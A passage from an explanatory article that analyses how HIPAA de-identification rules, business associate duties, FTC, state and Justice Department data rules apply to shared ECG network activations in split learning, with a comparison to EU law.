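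The last item on the list is even broader. HHS says a characteristic can be anything that distinguishes an individual and allows identification, and gives the example of a patient whose listed occupation is president of the state university, which anyone could use to look up the patient's name. An ECG allows identification only by someone who has a named recording of the same patient, so a hospital could argue that it distinguishes patients without identifying them. This is probably the best defence of the usual practice, but it is weaker if the recipient is another hospital, which may have named recordings of the same patients.

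### Activations as derivatives and codes

Data also fail Safe Harbor if they contain parts or derivatives of the listed identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. If an ECG is a biometric identifier, activations that still contain the patient's distinctive ECG pattern would probably fail too.

Even if an ECG is not on the list, activations might count as an identifying code. HHS says that a hospital using Safe Harbor must generally remove codes derived from protected health information. One of its examples is a hash, a scrambled value calculated from data such as a name. If the calculation uses no secret key, a recipient can hash a list of known names and look for matches. A partner hospital that has the client's layers could do much the same by running its named ECGs through them and comparing the activations.

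The objection is that a code labels a record, while activations are its content. The regulation's phrase "code or other means of record identification" gives this reading some support. HHS has not addressed the point.

An expert has more freedom and may approve derived codes if the hospital keeps the key secret. The weights of the client's layers resemble a key, but keeping them secret gives much less protection because attacks such as SDAR can work without them.

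### What a hospital has to know

HHS defines actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge" that someone could identify a patient from the remaining data. Reading about re-identification methods does not give a hospital actual knowledge, because HHS does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient has the skills to use them. A hospital could therefore read Macierzanka and colleagues' study and still use Safe Harbor for its ECGs.

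A hospital could not treat shared activations as de-identified if the recipient had told it about an algorithm that identifies the patients. The rule is less clear if the hospital knows only that a partner has some of the same patients' ECGs and a copy of the client's layers. HHS's examples involve risks so obvious that the hospital must have recognised them, whereas nobody has yet shown that a partner could use those ECGs and layers to match activations to patients.

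Safe Harbor's actual-knowledge condition gives hospitals a reason not to test whether patients can be recognised from their activations. A hospital that manages to recognise patients may acquire actual knowledge and lose Safe Harbor, which it could have kept using if it had never run the test. Under European law, the same test would be a sensible part of the required impact assessment.

### How an expert might judge activations

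HHS suggests that experts consider three properties of the data. The last column applies them to the heartbeat network:

| Property | HHS's low-risk example | HHS's high-risk example | Activations of heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicability: does it stay the same for a person? | Blood glucose | Date of birth | Probably in between, since ECG recognition declines slowly over the years |
| Availability: who has it with a name attached? | Laboratory results | Birth and marriage records | Few outsiders, but many hospitals have ECGs from which to compute it |
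| Distinguishability: does it single a person out? | Birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code, unique for about 0.04% of US residents | Date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code, unique for over 50% | Each set of numbers is almost certainly unique, but nobody has tested whether it singles out a person |

HHS points out that unique data do not identify anyone without a source of names. A cloud company with no ECGs has no such source, so an expert could well conclude that the risk of identification is very small.

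The partner hospital with 200 shared patients is different. Suppose that it knows who they are, and that activations are as recognisable as the full ECGs in Scagnetto's first study, where the model accepted 82% of genuine pairs and one in 10,000 false ones. Searching 10,000 records, one per patient, for each of the 200 people would produce

true matches: 200 × 0.82 = 164

false matches: 200 × 10,000 × 0.0001 = 200.

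About 45% of the matches would be right. If the records also gave sex and age decade, each search would have about 1,000 candidates, only 20 matches would be false, and 89% would be right. Real activations may be much harder to recognise, but an expert would need evidence of that before calling the risk very small.

Some experts certify data for a limited time because technology changes. That would suit activations, given how quickly attacks have improved. An expert can also consider a contract that forbids the recipient from identifying anyone. HHS expects the expert to look for the record most vulnerable to identification.

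### When a server operator becomes a business associate

If the activations are protected health information, a company that runs the server on a hospital's behalf is the hospital's business associate under HIPAA. The hospital then needs a contract with the company, and the company must follow parts of HIPAA itself. If the activations are de-identified, the company receives no protected information and the hospital doesn't need the contract. A hospital that is unsure can sign one anyway, without deciding whether an ECG is a biometric identifier.

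Encrypting the activations would probably not change the company's status. In separate guidance from 2016, HHS treats a cloud company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted patient data and does not have the decryption key.

A business associate contract does not make every use of the activations lawful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a business associate may combine data from several hospitals for analyses that relate to their "health care operations". These operations include improving the quality of care, but a study meant mainly to produce general knowledge counts as research. For research with protected information, a hospital usually needs each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. A company that uses the activations to develop its own product is not working on the hospital's behalf, so the contract would not cover that use.

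In most cases the hospital must also limit what it discloses to the minimum necessary for the purpose. Sending activations instead of ECGs may help the hospital meet this requirement. Sending the diagnoses too, as in plain split learning, is harder to justify if the U-shaped variant would work equally well.

Hospitals can also share a limited data set for research, public health or health care operations. The hospital removes 16 kinds of identifier but may keep dates, towns and ZIP codes, and the recipient signs an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. The 16 include biometric identifiers but not the last item on the Safe Harbor list, which covers any other "unique characteristic". A hospital could therefore include ECGs if they fall only under that last item, but not if they are biometric identifiers.

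### Data from watches and apps

HIPAA generally stops protecting a record once a patient has moved it to an app they chose. Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that patients will get their records faster under the amended Privacy Rule, so these transfers may become more common.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies that keep personal health records but are not covered by HIPAA. Amendments that took effect in July 2024 made clear that the rule can apply to health apps and connected devices. A company must notify the FTC and its customers if someone obtains the customers' identifiable health data without authorisation, whether through hacking or because the company itself shared the data. A watch company that sent customers' activations to an outside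 server without permission might therefore have to notify them and the FTC, if there was a reasonable basis to believe the activations could identify the customers.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which mostly took effect in March 2024, requires companies to get consent before sharing health data for anything beyond the service the customer requested, and lets customers sue over violations. The act covers bodily measurements and biometric data, but exempts de-identified data and information that HIPAA already protects.

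State laws differ on whether an ECG used to identify someone is biometric data. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry, so it does not cover an ECG used to unlock a watch. California's Consumer Privacy Act covers physiological characteristics that a company uses, or intends to use, to establish identity, which would include such an ECG. A 2020 amendment to the California law also generally forbids anyone to re-identify patient data that was de-identified under HIPAA.

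### Data sent to certain countries

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect in April 2025, is meant to keep Americans' data from hostile governments. It covers health data on more than 10,000 US people, counted over 12 months, even if the holder has anonymised, de-identified or encrypted the data. As first issued, it named six countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and extended to companies at least half-owned from those countries. It prohibits selling or licensing such data to these countries or companies, and allows hiring the companies as vendors only under federal security requirements. Exemptions include some for federally funded research and clinical trials.

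The rule defines health data as information that reveals a person's condition, which seems to include activations that a server can turn into a diagnosis. If it does, a US hospital that hired a Chinese-owned cloud company to run its server would have to meet the security requirements, even if an expert had certified the activations as de-identified. The hospital in the test cases, with exactly 10,000 patients, would be one patient short of the threshold.

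The threshold for biometric identifiers is lower, at more than 1,000 people. But the definition covers characteristics used to recognise a person, so it is more likely to apply to a watch company's login system than to a hospital's heartbeat classifier.

### The same cases in Europe and the United States

| Case | European Union | United States, under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with no ECGs, working for the hospital | Personal data for both | Protected, with a business associate contract, unless the hospital de-identifies the activations first |
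| Cloud company with no ECGs, working independently | Possibly anonymous for the company; personal data for the hospital | An expert could well approve, and then neither has HIPAA duties for the shared activations |
| Partner hospital with 200 of the same patients | Safer to treat as personal data for both | Safe Harbor may be available without actual knowledge; an expert would probably not approve without new evidence |
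| Sum of updates from 10,000 patients | Probably anonymous, if nobody can isolate one patient's contribution | Probably not protected, like the average age of a health plan's members |

European and US rules differ most for the hospital that sends the data. In Europe, the hospital keeps its data protection duties because it can still connect the activations to its patients. Under HIPAA, the data can still count as de-identified if the hospital keeps a list linking random codes to patients' names, as long as it doesn't derive the codes from information about the patients or disclose the list.

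The two systems are closer on combined updates. HHS expects experts to consider whether a recipient could combine a release with earlier versions of the same data. This would cover cases where hospitals repeat a training step after one patient withdraws and so expose that patient's gradient.

US and EU rules can diverge again when a hospital uses the trained network to diagnose a new patient, because the EDPB clearly counts the patient's activations as personal data. A US hospital could attach a random code to the activations, send them to the company and match the returned diagnosis to the patient itself. If the activations met Safe Harbor, HIPAA would not restrict what the company did with them.
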